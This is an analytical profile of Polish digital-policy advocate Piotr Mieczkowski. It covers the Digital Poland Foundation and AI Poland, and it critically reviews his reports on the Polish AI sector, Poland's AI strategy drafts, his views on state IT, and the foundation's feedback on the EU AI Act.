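# Piotr Mieczkowski on Poland's AI strategy and digital policy

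## Who is Piotr Mieczkowski, and what is the Digital Poland Foundation?

Piotr Mieczkowski is a Polish telecoms and technology consultant who now works mainly on digital policy. He is managing director of the Digital Poland Foundation (Fundacja Digital Poland), a Warsaw non-profit that a group of companies founded in 2017, and he holds posts in Polish and European AI industry bodies. He has written and edited reports on the Polish AI sector and comments on Polish and EU digital law. He argues for technological sovereignty, by which he means roughly that a state should control its key digital resources and not depend on one supplier.

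Much of his work responds to the AI Act, EU Regulation 2024/1689, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The Act bans a few uses, places heavy requirements on systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and places none on most ordinary software. Poland's government adopted the first version of its national AI strategy, the AI Policy, in 2020 and plans a successor that would run to 2030. The officials revising the text in 2024 included a research director at the state institute NASK. The OECD's conference biography *Filip Konopczynski* describes the director's work for the digital ministry.

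The Digital Economy and Society Index (DESI) compares EU member states on measures such as connectivity, digital skills and online public services. The European Commission now publishes it in its Digital Decade reports. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. The best-known Polish ones are Bielik and PLLuM. Częstochowa was the first Polish city to try PLLuM in its offices, according to the July issue of the European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2025).

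### Career and posts

Mieczkowski has spent about twenty years in telecoms, media and technology. Infoshare's conference biography, *Piotr Mieczkowski*, says his former employers include the telecoms companies Polkomtel and Orange Polska, the television and telecoms group Cyfrowy Polsat, the consultancy EY, Shell Polska, and NCBiR, the state agency that funds applied research. It also credits him with more than 35 projects for clients, most of them network operators such as Orange, T-Mobile, Vodafone, Telenor and Saudi Telekom Company. He has also worked for the Polish telecoms regulator UKE and for regulators in Hungary, Georgia, Latvia and Lithuania. The biography gives no dates for these jobs.

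His background is more in markets, regulation and public programmes than in building AI systems. But he was discussing AI fairly early. In May 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released, he was on an Infoshare panel about AI in Poland and Poles in AI.

Mieczkowski was already managing director and a member of the management board when the Digital Poland Foundation announced a change of leadership in August 2024 (Digital Poland Foundation, 2024). He kept both roles when the council renewed the board in July 2025 (Digital Poland Foundation, 2025) and when the foundation named its board in June 2026.

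Most of his other posts date from 2025. In June he became president of AI Poland, an industry initiative within KIGEiT, the Polish chamber of commerce for electronics and telecommunications. That summer the European AI Forum, a federation of national AI associations, elected him vice-president alongside Chloé Plédel of Hub France IA. He had previously sat on the federation's board. Its announcement of the election also described him as a KIGEiT board member. An older Infoshare biography, online by April 2025, doesn't mention the KIGEiT seat, so he may well have taken it that year, though the biography could simply have left it out.

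The older biography lists a government role that the newer one omits, as an expert to the Council of Ministers Committee for Digital Affairs, the cabinet committee that coordinates the state's digital projects. Neither biography dates the appointment, so it is clear only that he presented himself as an expert to the committee in or before early 2025 and later stopped doing so. The committee is easy to confuse with the Council for Digital Affairs, a separate advisory body whose members support both the committee and the ministry, as gov.pl's *Council for Digital Affairs* explains.

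### The foundation and the companies behind it

Six companies launched the foundation in June 2017 at the Impact'17 conference in Kraków. MCI Capital's *Six innovative companies established Digital Poland Foundation* (2017) lists them: the investment firm MCI Capital, the property developer Ghelamco, the drug maker Polpharma, T-Mobile Polska, the media group Onet-RAS Polska, and Dirlango, founded by Łukasz Wejchert. They worked with Digital Switzerland, a similar alliance dating from 2015. Its founder, Marc Walder, was chief executive of the Swiss publisher Ringier, which had a stake in Onet-RAS. The Polish foundation's first president, Aleksander Kutela, came from Onet-RAS. A sister foundation started in Serbia in the same period.

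Kutela later chaired the foundation's council and stepped down in August 2024. Igor Zacharjasz, a manager at the payments company Visa, took over. At the same time, Michał Boni, a former Polish digital minister and member of the European Parliament, replaced Dominika Bettman as president of the management board. The council has reappointed Boni twice since.

The founding companies help run the Digital Poland Foundation. According to the foundation's *Foundation structure* page, its council consists of the heads of founder and partner companies. The council meets four times a year, and each member sponsors one or more initiatives. The companies also assign the members of a programme board, which meets every month. Four of the seven management board members work for founding companies: one for Polpharma, one for T-Mobile Polska and two for the media company Ringier Axel Springer Polska. Mieczkowski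 is one of the three listed on the same page as working for the foundation itself.

The companies that fund the foundation have changed over time, and sources disagree about Microsoft. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, in *Digital Poland Foundation*, names Polpharma, Microsoft, Visa and T-Mobile Polska as examples of member companies. The same wording appears in Jatkiewicz's *Digital Poland*, dated 27 July 2024. An undated employer profile, Bialystok University of Technology's *Digital Poland*, also lists Microsoft, along with KPMG and Schneider Electric. But the foundation's own announcement of August 2024, published only days after the EU update, does not include Microsoft among its founders and partners. Nor does its July 2025 list of nine companies: Visa, T-Mobile Polska, Polpharma, Fujitsu, Motorola, Symfonia, the law firm Baker McKenzie, and the media companies TVN Warner Bros.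 Discovery and Ringier Axel Springer Polska. Most likely, Microsoft was once a member but had left by 2024, and the EU page was out of date.

These lists don't include amounts, so they don't show how much any one company contributes. Some publications are also partly funded with public money. The Digital Poland Foundation used its own statutory funds for *Invest in digital Poland* (2021), and the Polish Investment and Trade Agency paid for the graphic design.

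English-language sources regularly use the name "Digital Poland" for a different organisation, Związek Cyfrowa Polska. This trade association, led by Michał Kanownik, represents the largest makers and distributors of electrical and electronic equipment in Poland. The European Economic Congress' speaker page *AI in Poland* calls it the "Digital Poland Association". So does the June 2025 programme in Trojmiasto.pl's *Digital Summit*, for the Gdańsk event where Mieczkowski's foundation launched AI Poland.

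The subjects overlap as well. In a September 2026 interview with naTemat, *Polska liderem cyfrowej rewolucji w Europie*, Kanownik called for more capital, wider AI use in small firms and regulation that does not hold back innovation. A reader who found those demands under the heading "Digital Poland" could easily mistake them for Mieczkowski's.

### What the foundation does

A large share of the foundation's work is public education. Its biggest event is the Digital Festival, about six weeks of talks, training and online material every autumn. According to the Digital Poland Foundation's *The 7th edition of the Digital Festival is behind us* (2025), the 2025 festival had over 115 events and reached 2.2 million people directly. For 2026, the foundation reported more than 85 events and over 2.1 million participants.

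Those totals call for some caution. The 2025 figure counts people who accessed festival content, and two of the foundation's founders, the media companies TVN Warner Bros. Discovery and Ringier Axel Springer Polska, were the festival's strategic partners. Far fewer people attended in person. The Night of Innovation, with over 90 events in 12 cities, drew a little over 5,000 people. Modern Senior, the programme for older people, trained more than 15,000 people in 2025 and distributed over 5,600 guides to the digital world, in print and online.

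The foundation also publishes Digital Shapers, an annual list of people in business, science and administration that it calls the "Digital Oscars". The eighth edition honoured 20 people, according to the Digital Poland Foundation's *The Digital Oscars have been awarded!* (2026). Another of its lists, Digital Champions CEE, ranks the 100 most valuable technology firms in Central and Eastern Europe. Mieczkowski co-wrote the 2025 edition, according to the Digital Poland Foundation's *Digital Champions CEE 2025* (2025), and presented the next one in Warsaw. The Digital Poland Foundation's *Digital Champions CEE 2026* (2026) put the combined value of the 100 firms at 127.9 billion dollars, about 9 per cent more than a year earlier.

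The Digital Poland Foundation also does research and lobbying, and most of Mieczkowski's own output is part of this work. The foundation calls it "research and advocacy", comments on draft laws, and invites anyone who wants a study to get in touch. Its publications include reports on the Polish AI sector, a map of Polish AI that it advertised on a European Commission forum, and regular opinion surveys. One survey found that 77 per cent of Poles had come across disinformation. The foundation's *Seven out of ten Poles are willing to pay extra* (2026) covers another survey, on technological sovereignty. In June 2026 the foundation announced further reports on disinformation and the European digital identity wallet, and a fifth edition of *Time for the Digital Economy*, its recommendations for national policy.

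The Digital Poland Foundation has close relations with the government. The Ministry of Digital Affairs was an honorary partner of the 2025 festival, and in 2026 the foundation searched nationwide, on the ministry's behalf, for organisations that could help local authorities with open-source software. The foundation still criticises official plans. In 2026 it agreed with the diagnosis in the draft Digital Competence Development Programme for 2030, but objected that the draft did not show how the planned measures would reach their targets. It asked for annual milestones and a way to judge whether the spending worked.

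### The founding of AI Poland

AI Poland brought the foundation's AI work into a formal industry body. More than 40 organisations set it up in Gdańsk in June 2025, during the Digital Summit and the European AI Forum's conference. The Digital Poland Foundation, which counts itself among the main founders, published a list of 41 members and a nine-person board with Mieczkowski as president. By March 2026 the number had passed 50, according to the Digital Poland Foundation's *Artificial intelligence with Polish roots* (2026). (An older promotional website of the foundation's, AIPoland, has almost the same name. The foundation built it with a partner called 10 Senses, and its address already appeared in the 2021 investment report.)

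Legally, the initiative is a section of KIGEiT, which had more than 216 members at the time and is one of four chambers in the Polish IT and telecoms industry. The initiative's members include companies that build AI products, such as Synerise, Nomagic, VoiceLab.ai and QED Software, and the Speakleash foundation, which develops Bielik. The telecoms groups Orange Polska, T-Mobile Polska, Netia and Cyfrowy Polsat also joined, as did law firms, consultants, a state telecoms research institute and a business named "Piotr Mieczkowski TMT". NASK and the Central Informatics Centre, both state bodies, have observer status.

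The official aims include networking, education, technical standards, promoting Polish products abroad, and representing the sector in Warsaw and Brussels, including in lawmaking. At the launch, Mieczkowski said that Polish organisations were already building large language models, and that joint projects, international consortia and faster adoption in business and government could make Poland a leader in the field.

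### The interests involved

Several of the same companies appear in Mieczkowski's career, the foundation and AI Poland. The table combines his Infoshare biography with the Digital Poland Foundation's July 2025 list of its founders and its list of AI Poland's founding members.

| Company | In Mieczkowski's career | Founder of the foundation | Founding member of AI Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile Polska | Client (as T-Mobile) | Yes | Yes |
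| Orange Polska | Employer and client | No | Yes |
| Cyfrowy Polsat | Employer | No | Yes |
| Netia | Client | No | Yes |
| Ringier Axel Springer Polska | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

Such overlap is common in a national industry of modest size. Who would gain from the policies he supports matters more, and the two organisations' interests differ somewhat. KIGEiT represents technology firms active in Poland, while AI Poland's members include companies that could sell AI systems to ministries, hospitals and city halls. Mieczkowski supports procurement rules that favour Polish or European suppliers, which could bring those companies business. In a 2025 paper with the German AI Association, the European AI Forum similarly asked governments to use public procurement to promote European AI, and asked the EU to delay some regulatory deadlines. The May–June issue of the forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2025)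 summarises the paper. Mieczkowski sits on the federation's board, but that does not make him the author of the paper, which states the federation's position.

The foundation's funders have much less to gain from such rules. Visa is American and Fujitsu is Japanese, so a preference for European suppliers would do little for either. Mieczkowski's campaign for technological sovereignty therefore suggests that he isn't simply repeating what the funders want.

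In 2025 the festival's theme was connectivity, and T-Mobile Polska was a partner. The foundation's survey that year found that 68 per cent of Poles expected the global technology giants to help pay for networks, as European operators have asked them to do. The Digital Poland Foundation's *Digital Festival 2025 takes off!* (2025) lists Agnieszka Jankowska among the planned participants in the opening debate. She is T-Mobile Polska's director of corporate and public affairs and also sits on the foundation's management board. The survey may be sound, but a sponsor had a stake in the answer, which is a good reason to check how the question was worded.

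Likewise, in procurement, a case for buying more European software can be right even when some of the people making it sell software, so it has to be judged on the evidence. Claims about how strong Polish AI companies are, or how far Poland lags in digital skills, can be compared with outside figures, including DESI.

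## What do his reports say about the strength of Polish AI and digital skills?

Mieczkowski has written two broad surveys of the Polish AI sector with Łukasz Borowiecki, an economist who runs the data science company 10 Senses. *State of Polish AI 2021* repeated the Digital Poland Foundation's *Map of the Polish AI* (2019) with more questions and more outside data. Both describe a young sector with capable engineers, small teams and too few customers in Poland.

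### The 2019 map

The foundation wanted to inform the national AI strategy, which several ministries were then drafting, and to answer investors who kept asking about Polish AI companies. It counted more than 260 companies, and over 160 of them filled in a questionnaire in October 2018. The foundation didn't explain in the map how it found the companies, though it invited missing ones to add themselves through an online form. It defined AI broadly, as devices and software that imitate mental functions such as learning, decision-making or speech recognition, which left firms some room to decide whether they belonged.

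Half of the respondents had introduced AI in the previous two years, and 43 per cent were based in Warsaw. Forty per cent had ten employees or fewer, and 58 per cent had no more than five people working on AI. The map gives the share with more than 20 people working on AI as 10 per cent in the foreword and 15 per cent in the summary. The lower figure is probably right, because it makes the size bands add up to about 100 per cent.

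Two-thirds of the companies said they relied entirely on their own money, though a fifth of those had also received grants or subsidies. Some 23 per cent had received venture capital. At least some AI revenue came from abroad for 73 per cent of the companies, and most of it did for 33 per cent. The Digital Poland Foundation took this as a sign of weak demand in Poland, where large companies are few and have smaller budgets than their western counterparts.

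The obstacle companies named most often, at 41 per cent, was that clients did not understand their own needs and so saw no benefit in AI. A lack of usable data came next (38 per cent), well ahead of the cost of the technology (26 per cent). These answers come from companies that sell AI, and a client who turned down a project because the product was poor would probably describe the problem differently.

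### What changed by 2021

More than 200 companies and institutions answered the survey for the second report in January and February 2021. About two-thirds were AI companies, and the rest were corporate AI teams, research centres and academic groups. Borowiecki and Mieczkowski added data from LinkedIn, Eurostat and the European Investment Bank, along with more than ten interviews and signed comments from 66 experts.

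The table compares the 2019 respondents with the AI companies in the 2021 sample.

| | 2019 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| No revenue from AI yet | 21% | 5% |
| Over 70% of revenue from AI | 36% | 46% |
| Some AI revenue from abroad | 73% | 63% |
| Only Polish clients | 27% | 32% |
| Fully self-financed | 66% | 74% |
| Venture capital | 23% | 21% |
| Five or fewer AI specialists | 58% | 49% |

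The clearest change is that far fewer companies were still waiting for their first AI income, which fits a sector where many firms had only just started in 2018. The smaller differences are weak evidence because the two surveys didn't follow the same firms. The fall in foreign sales may reflect more Polish companies finding customers at home, and doesn't necessarily mean that they were losing ground abroad.

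"Self-financed" was still a loose label in 2021, since about half of the AI companies had used grants from NCBiR, Mieczkowski's former employer. According to his biography in the report, he also co-created INFOSTRATEG, the agency's 840-million-zloty AI programme.

AI companies' main complaint was now that clients were not ready to invest in AI, which 48 per cent reported. Previously it had been clients' poor understanding of AI, though the answer options had also changed. Moving from a trial project to a working product was difficult for 41 per cent of AI companies. Among companies and corporate teams, 48 per cent found it hard to hire AI specialists.

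In one of several comments he signed himself, Mieczkowski discussed the slowdown in new AI companies. Seventeen per cent of respondents had started with AI in 2017, but only 9 per cent in 2020. He blamed the pandemic and caution about expensive new technology, and noted that the decline had begun by 2019. He may be right, but surveys like this also tend to miss the newest firms. According to the 2019 map, it might have undercounted companies that started late in 2018.

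In another comment he pointed out that companies find Polish public bodies harder to work with than foreign ones. Sixty per cent found it difficult to work with the Polish public sector, against 37 per cent for public sectors abroad. He concluded that people in Poland could achieve much more if they cooperated better. However, the two figures cover different groups of firms. The question about foreign governments did not apply to 41 per cent of respondents, compared with 24 per cent for the Polish one, and firms that win work from foreign governments may be unusually good at handling officials.

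Both authors had some stake in the subject. Borowiecki's company sells AI services and helped produce the 2021 report. Microsoft's Polish general manager co-signed the report's foreword as a member of the foundation's council. Microsoft had also commissioned an earlier publication on AI's potential in the Polish economy, *Iloraz sztucznej inteligencji* (Marczuk, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2019), and Mieczkowski wrote two of its chapters with Microsoft's Piotr Marczuk. None of this makes the survey results wrong, and many of them are unflattering to the sector.

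### Seventh in the EU, or twenty-fourth?

The 2021 report's best-known finding is that Poland ranks seventh in the EU by number of AI experts and first in Central and Eastern Europe. The report uses LinkedIn data and gives only shares. Poland had 4 per cent of the EU's AI experts, behind Germany, France, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden.

Poland is the EU's fifth most populous country, so seventh place is lower than its size would suggest. The gap is larger when Borowiecki and Mieczkowski adjust for the size of the workforce. Poland had 8 AI specialists per 10,000 economically active people, half the EU average of 16.

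| Country | Share of EU AI specialists | Rank | Per 10,000 active people | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 19% | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| France | 17% | 2 | 20 | 9 |
| Netherlands | 8% | 5 | 31 | 5 |
| Sweden | 5% | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Poland | 4% | 7 | 8 | 24 |
| Ireland | 4% | 8 | 51 | 2 |
| Estonia | 0.4% | 22 | 20 | 11 |

Poland's workforce is about 17 million, so 8 per 10,000 is roughly 14,000 people. At the EU average rate it would have about 27,000, close to the Dutch total. Ranked by this rate, Poland drops from first to eighth among the eleven eastern members, although after rounding it is level with Czechia, Hungary and Latvia.

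The Digital Poland Foundation had already published much the same result in *Sztuczna inteligencja w Polsce* (2020), a study of AI experts with a foreword by Mieczkowski and managers from Microsoft and Accenture. The study used LinkedIn data from 2019 and divided each country's share of the EU's AI specialists by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Ireland scored 3.5 and Poland 0.44, which again put Poland 24th.

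Poland ranked ninth in that study by number of specialists, with 3 per cent of the total. Brexit explains much of its later rise to seventh. Britain had 24 per cent of all specialists in the earlier data, and excluding it raises Poland's share from 3 to 3.9 per cent.

The Lublin technology site lwit.lublin.eu opened its summary of the 2020 study with the 24th place and said that the comparison "debunks the myth" of Poland's many AI experts. But the site's *Digital Poland State of Polish AI*, on the 2021 report, opened with the seventh and first places and left out the 24th. It also mistakenly said that 32 per cent of companies had only foreign clients, when in fact they had only Polish ones. Borowiecki and Mieczkowski give both rankings in their own summary, so the omission was the site's.

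LinkedIn is an imperfect source for either ranking. The 2020 study counted people who listed skills in both statistical modelling and processing large datasets. Only 4.5 per cent of them listed TensorFlow, then the most popular tool among Polish AI companies, so many of these "AI experts" may have been data analysts more generally. If Poles use LinkedIn less than the Irish or the Dutch, the real gap is smaller than it looks.

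In the 2020 study, 58 per cent of the specialists in Poland worked in software and IT services, compared with 41 per cent across the EU. Only 13 per cent worked in education and research, about half the EU share. Women made up 13 per cent of the specialists, one of the lowest proportions in the EU. The Digital Poland Foundation also found a shortage of computer vision experts.

### Researchers and recommendations

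By a broad count, Poland has many AI researchers. In a 2019 study, the Digital Poland Foundation and OPI PIB, a state institute that runs databases on Polish science, found 6,500 people who had published on AI between 2013 and 2018, with 12,000 publications among them. One publication with a matching keyword in those six years was enough to be counted, and the total includes 369 management scholars. About 1,500 were computer scientists, who produced some 5,300 of the publications.

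Poland looks much weaker in top talent. The 2021 report puts the number of leading computer scientists at 0.5 per million active people in Poland, compared with 6 in the EU. It also cites data showing that, among the top 0.5 per cent of AI researchers, Poland educated 4 per cent of the EU's group and employed none. The group is so small that 4 per cent may mean only one or two people, so this is weak evidence of a brain drain.

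Borowiecki and Mieczkowski put science first in their recommendations. They ask the National Science Centre, which funds basic research, to finance ambitious AI projects on problems such as cancer, farming and transport. They want the state to support research teams instead of lone researchers, raise academic salaries from PhD students upwards, and back at least two scientific events. Borowiecki explains in a signed comment that companies work on what brings in money, so universities have to train the experts.

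For business, the two authors recommend:

- a public bank of labelled data, for example annotated ultrasound scans
- tax relief for automation that covers AI software as well as robots, possibly as a grant of 300,000 zlotys for each small or medium-sized firm
- templates to help officials write tenders for AI
- innovation hubs where smaller firms can learn about the technology
- joint stands at trade fairs abroad and a single website promoting Polish technology

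They also call for the government's AI Policy to have a budget, measurable targets, an annual meeting with the industry, and someone responsible for each task.

Respondents rated 35 ideas from 1 to 5, and the recommendations only partly follow their answers. Promotion abroad scored highest (4.55), followed by tax incentives for research (4.32) and access to good public data (4.24). Coding classes in schools came fifth, but the recommendations omit them. Training for public employees was among the five least popular ideas, yet the recommendations include a basic AI course for senior officials and the heads of state-owned companies. This seems sensible given how many companies struggled with the public sector. The least popular idea was a government computing platform for AI (2.66).

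Some of the advice would help the foundation itself. The authors ask the government to support initiatives such as the foundation's Digital Festival and its website, aipoland.org.

The report also says that society must not be afraid of innovation and should be open to automating work, especially in an ageing country like Poland. It favours free courses as the remedy. By then, more than 8,000 people in Poland had signed up for the Polish version of Elements of AI, a Finnish online course that the foundation helped bring to the country.

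### AI adoption and digital skills today

According to the 2021 report, only 6 per cent of large Polish companies used machine learning, compared with 11 per cent in the EU. In Eurostat data reported in July 2025, the share of Polish firms using AI was 5.9 per cent. The two figures measure different things. The older one covers companies with at least 250 employees that used machine learning to analyse big data themselves, while the newer one covers firms with ten or more employees and several kinds of AI. Small firms generally adopt technology later, so the newer figure probably represents progress. Statistics Poland's figure for 2025 was higher, at 8.7 per cent.

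Digital skills are part of the explanation. In a comment for the 2021 report, Ignacy Święcicki of the Polish Economic Institute said that 21 per cent of Polish adults had above-basic digital skills, compared with 31 per cent in the EU. He also cited a survey in which over 40 per cent of companies agreed that the need to digitise quickly was a passing fad. These figures support what the AI companies said about their clients, and they come from a source that wasn't trying to sell those clients anything.

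DESI used to combine such measures into one score, and in 2022 firms' use of digital technology counted for a quarter of it. The Commission stopped publishing the ranking after that and now tracks the separate indicators against EU targets for 2030. These include 80 per cent of adults having at least basic digital skills and 75 per cent of firms using cloud services, big data or AI. Mieczkowski has said little about DESI itself.

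In March 2026 he said adoption is uneven because freelancers and microfirms, small and medium-sized firms, and large companies face different obstacles. The data in his 2021 report support at least part of this. About 26 per cent of large Polish companies analysed big data, not far below the EU's 31 per cent, but only 7 per cent of smaller Polish firms did, compared with 12 per cent in the EU. Freelancers and microfirms are harder to judge because Eurostat's adoption figures leave out businesses with fewer than ten employees.

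## What does he want from Poland's AI strategy and from the EU AI Act?

Mieczkowski mostly wants the Polish state to be better organised. In 2021 he and Borowiecki asked for clear targets and responsibilities in the government's AI Policy. In 2026 he went further and argued for a single authority over the state's IT systems. Two organisations he belongs to have also taken positions on the AI Act. The foundation commented on the first draft in 2021, and the European AI Forum later asked for some deadlines to be moved.

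### The AI Policy and its planned successor

Poland's first AI strategy, Rada Ministrów's (the Polish cabinet's) *Polityka dla rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce od roku 2020* (2020), set short-, medium- and long-term goals in six areas: society, innovative companies, science, education, international cooperation and the public sector. The resolution that adopted it, Rada Ministrów's *Uchwała nr 196 Rady Ministrów* (2021), requires the digital minister to carry out the policy and report to the cabinet by 1 September each year. This report goes to other ministers, whereas Borowiecki and Mieczkowski wanted an annual meeting with the industry.

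The planned successor has many of the measurable targets they asked for. By 2030, according to the draft of Rada Ministrów's *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 r*, the government wants to:

- raise the computing power for AI in PLGrid, the national research computing network, from 3 to 40 exaflops
- give at least 30 per cent of the population above-basic skills in using AI
- increase the number of graduates in AI-related subjects by 80 per cent and of AI doctorates by 50 per cent
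- have at least 80 per cent of bodies with public duties use AI tools
- test the Polish language model PLLuM in at least 1,000 public bodies.

The target for business looks weaker. In the draft, officials forecast that 6.8 per cent of Polish firms would use AI in 2030 on the current trend, and set a target of 10 per cent. But Statistics Poland already put the share at 8.7 per cent in 2025, so reaching 10 per cent may not take much effort.

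The government is already putting some money into AI. A government planning document on gov.pl, apparently an earlier draft of the policy, listed 33 million zloty spent on language models to date and another 20–30 million planned each year. It also listed 162 million zloty in 2026 for AI Factories, which are specialised supercomputing centres. In July 2026 the cabinet backed a Polish bid for one of the EU's much larger AI gigafactories with more than 400 million zloty, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa buduje potęgę AI. Polska chce inwestycji wartej ponad 10 mld zł* (2026). Private consortia would build and run the centre, and the state would buy part of its computing power. The private role may matter to the industry, since a government computing platform was the least popular of the 35 ideas in the 2021 survey.

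The new policy still seems to be a draft. Rada Ministrów's *w sprawie ustanowienia „Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 roku* (2026), a draft resolution of 15 April 2026, would adopt it and repeal the 2020 version. Business groups were still commenting in June, and there appear to be no reports that it was adopted by early December. On 9 June the cabinet adopted a separate strategy for digitalising the whole state, Rada Ministrów's *Strategia Cyfryzacji Państwa* (2026).

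Other business groups have asked for much the same things as Mieczkowski. PIIT, an IT and telecoms chamber separate from KIGEiT, objected in *Uwagi do Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji do 2030 roku* (2025) that an earlier draft of the policy had too few means of implementation and no measurable indicators for key parts. AI Chamber, a separate organisation from AI Poland, wanted tax relief for firms that adopt AI and a short operational plan that businesses could understand, according to Bankier.pl's *Przedsiębiorcy chcą „ulgi na adopcję AI* (2026). In 2021, Borowiecki and Mieczkowski had already recommended tax relief covering AI software.

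### Too many IT departments

The 2021 recommendations were joint work, but in *Francja, Niemcy i Dania na drodze do suwerenności cyfrowej*, Mieczkowski (2026) gives his own view of what is wrong with the state's IT. Only a small part of this June essay is about AI. He signed it as a KIGEiT board member and vice-president of the European AI Forum.

The first problem Mieczkowski identifies is that each ministry builds its own systems with its own programmers, as if every department of a company had a separate IT department. Poland has a plan for how state systems should fit together, but nobody enforces it effectively. He lists five of the bodies that work in parallel, including the Central Informatics Centre (an observer at AI Poland), the e-Health Centre and the finance ministry's IT centre. Local authorities add their own systems, and he cites unnamed experts who estimate that they spend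 as much on IT as the central administration.

He argues that this leads to duplicated work, higher costs and systems that cannot exchange data. Public bodies also compete with private companies for programmers. He uses the term "nationalisation of IT" for the state writing software that it could order from Polish firms. The resulting systems, he says, are usually closed, expensive and hard to maintain.

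This is plausible, and the government agrees with part of it. Its draft AI Policy names poor coordination between institutions as a problem. But Mieczkowski doesn't give a total for the spending or an example of two ministries paying for the same thing, and he doesn't compare the cost of a system the state built with one it bought. Part of his complaint is that much of the spending is hidden in scattered budgets, which would explain the missing total but also means he can't know how large the waste is. KIGEiT's members could win some of the orders he wants the state to place.

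### France, Germany and Denmark

Mieczkowski then describes three countries that he thinks are ahead of Poland.

France is his example of centralisation. A new national office for digital affairs and AI, Ariane, is to replace scattered structures and set common standards for every ministry. The state is building a "French Stack" of its own cloud, communication and AI tools. He writes that the state has begun moving millions of office computers from Windows to Linux, replacing Microsoft Teams and Zoom with its tool Visio, and moving medical data from Microsoft's cloud to European ones. France also supports private technology firms through its investment programme France 2030 and the public bank Bpifrance.

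Germany's states and municipalities had thousands of incompatible systems. Mieczkowski says the country responded with the Deutschland-Stack, a shared set of open standards that requires every administrative system to be able to exchange data through open interfaces. The digital ministry and a joint IT planning council coordinate all levels of government. New model contracts oblige public buyers to prefer open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse, and code that the public pays for should be available to other institutions.

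Denmark is more decentralised. He writes that its digital agency sits in the finance ministry, which ties digital policy to control of public spending. Municipalities save on licence fees by sharing open-source software through a community called OS2. The state keeps control of key services such as digital identity but lets commercial contractors that meet strict security requirements work on them.

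Mieczkowski cites no sources for these descriptions, and some details are inaccurate. He makes a minor mistake about Germany, saying that the chancellor meets 16 state premiers as well as the mayors of Berlin, Hamburg and Bremen, when those mayors are three of the 16. The mistake about Denmark is more serious. Denmark moved its digital agency from the finance ministry to a new digital ministry in December 2022, so unless a later government moved it back, the link with spending control that he praises no longer existed when he wrote.

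The French example also fits badly with his complaint about state-built software. France's central digital directorate developed Visio itself. If that is a success, a state can write good software, and Poland's problem may be that many separate teams write it without common standards.

He concludes that a modern digital state needs, above all, a strong centre of coordination. His three cases support a weaker version of this claim, since in all of them somebody sets common standards and public bodies reuse open-source software. But France relies on a central office that gives orders, Germany on agreement between levels of government, and Denmark partly on municipalities that choose to work together. Only the French model comes close to the single authority he wants for Poland, and it is too new to have shown whether it saves money. The Danish model, which he calls equally effective, is the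 least centralised of the three. He doesn't discuss any country where centralisation failed.

### What he would change in Poland

Mieczkowski wants one structure to manage the state's digital affairs, with a suitable budget and real power over the design of state systems. In 2017 the digital minister proposed something similar, a strong digitalisation agency, but Poland never created it.

He wants to require public bodies to report all their IT spending, from laptops to consultancy, to a register at the state telecoms institute, Instytut Łączności. They would also have to state what percentage of their software and hardware is European. He wants officials to use ready-made contracts, order from private companies and prefer suppliers from Poland and the rest of Europe. Central medical databases would run only on Polish clouds or those of certified European suppliers, which would exclude Amazon,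 Microsoft and Google.

Full reporting is the best of these proposals. It needs no new authority, and within a few years it would show whether the duplication is as bad as he thinks. The rule on medical data is harder to judge, because he doesn't estimate what it would cost or ask whether European suppliers could handle the work.

The draft AI Policy would give him some of this. It includes a shared platform of data and AI models for public administration, and model AI assistants for officials in central, regional and local government. But the digital minister would coordinate the policy, so there would be no separate authority of the kind he wants.

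### What the foundation asked for in the AI Act

In 2021 the Digital Poland Foundation and six other national AI associations, from Germany, France, Austria, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Croatia, commented on the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. Their joint text, *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, does not carry Mieczkowski's name. The associations welcomed sorting AI systems by risk but found the categories too vague. They also warned that small and medium-sized companies would struggle to assess their products without guidelines.

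The table compares their main requests with the Act the EU adopted in 2024. A sandbox is a controlled setting where companies can test new systems.

| Request in 2021 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| A narrower definition of AI | Largely met: the definition leaves out software that only follows rules written by people |
| The same bans and duties for other technology with the same effects | Not met: the Act covers only AI |
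| Guidelines for each industry, written with developers | Partly met: the European Commission must publish guidelines, including examples of high-risk uses |
| More realistic demands on training data | Largely met: data must be free of errors only as far as possible |
| Equal sanctions and audits in all countries | Partly met: the maximum fines are the same, but countries choose their own authorities |
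| Sandboxes that start-ups run themselves | Not met: public authorities set them up and supervise them |
| A full ban on police use of remote biometric identification, live or afterwards | Not met: the Act keeps exceptions for live use and allows later use under conditions |

Two of the associations' requests would have made the Act stricter. They wanted a full ban on biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places, because they feared mass surveillance. They also wanted the Act to cover technology that does the same things without AI, because they saw that a company could otherwise escape the rules by using a method outside the Act's definition of AI.

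Their sandbox proposal is the least convincing. Start-ups would have followed a code of conduct, with no obligation to involve a supervisor, and would have had to comply fully only once they had found a market for their product. But a hiring system can treat people unfairly during a trial too, and the people affected would have had little protection. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the request for equal rules everywhere.

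By 2025 the European AI Forum was asking for later deadlines, and that November the European Commission proposed something similar in its Digital Omnibus package. The rules for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, would wait until technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A draft European Parliament report proposed making those later dates fixed, according to *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a brief from the think tank interface. Poland had also made simpler digital rules a priority of its EU presidency in early 2025.

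### Poland's AI law and its new regulator

EU countries have to choose the authorities that enforce the AI Act. Poland did so in a law that the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, passed on 11 June 2026 (Rzeczpospolita, *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę*, 2026). The final text appeared in the official journal on 27 July (Dziennik Ustaw, *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*, 2026). Most of the law took effect two weeks later, and the rules on inspections, legal opinions and fines followed in late October.

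The law creates the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, known by its Polish initials as KRiBSI. It has a chair, two deputies and four members, one each from the authorities for competition, finance, broadcasting and telecoms. The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the consent of the Senate, the upper house.

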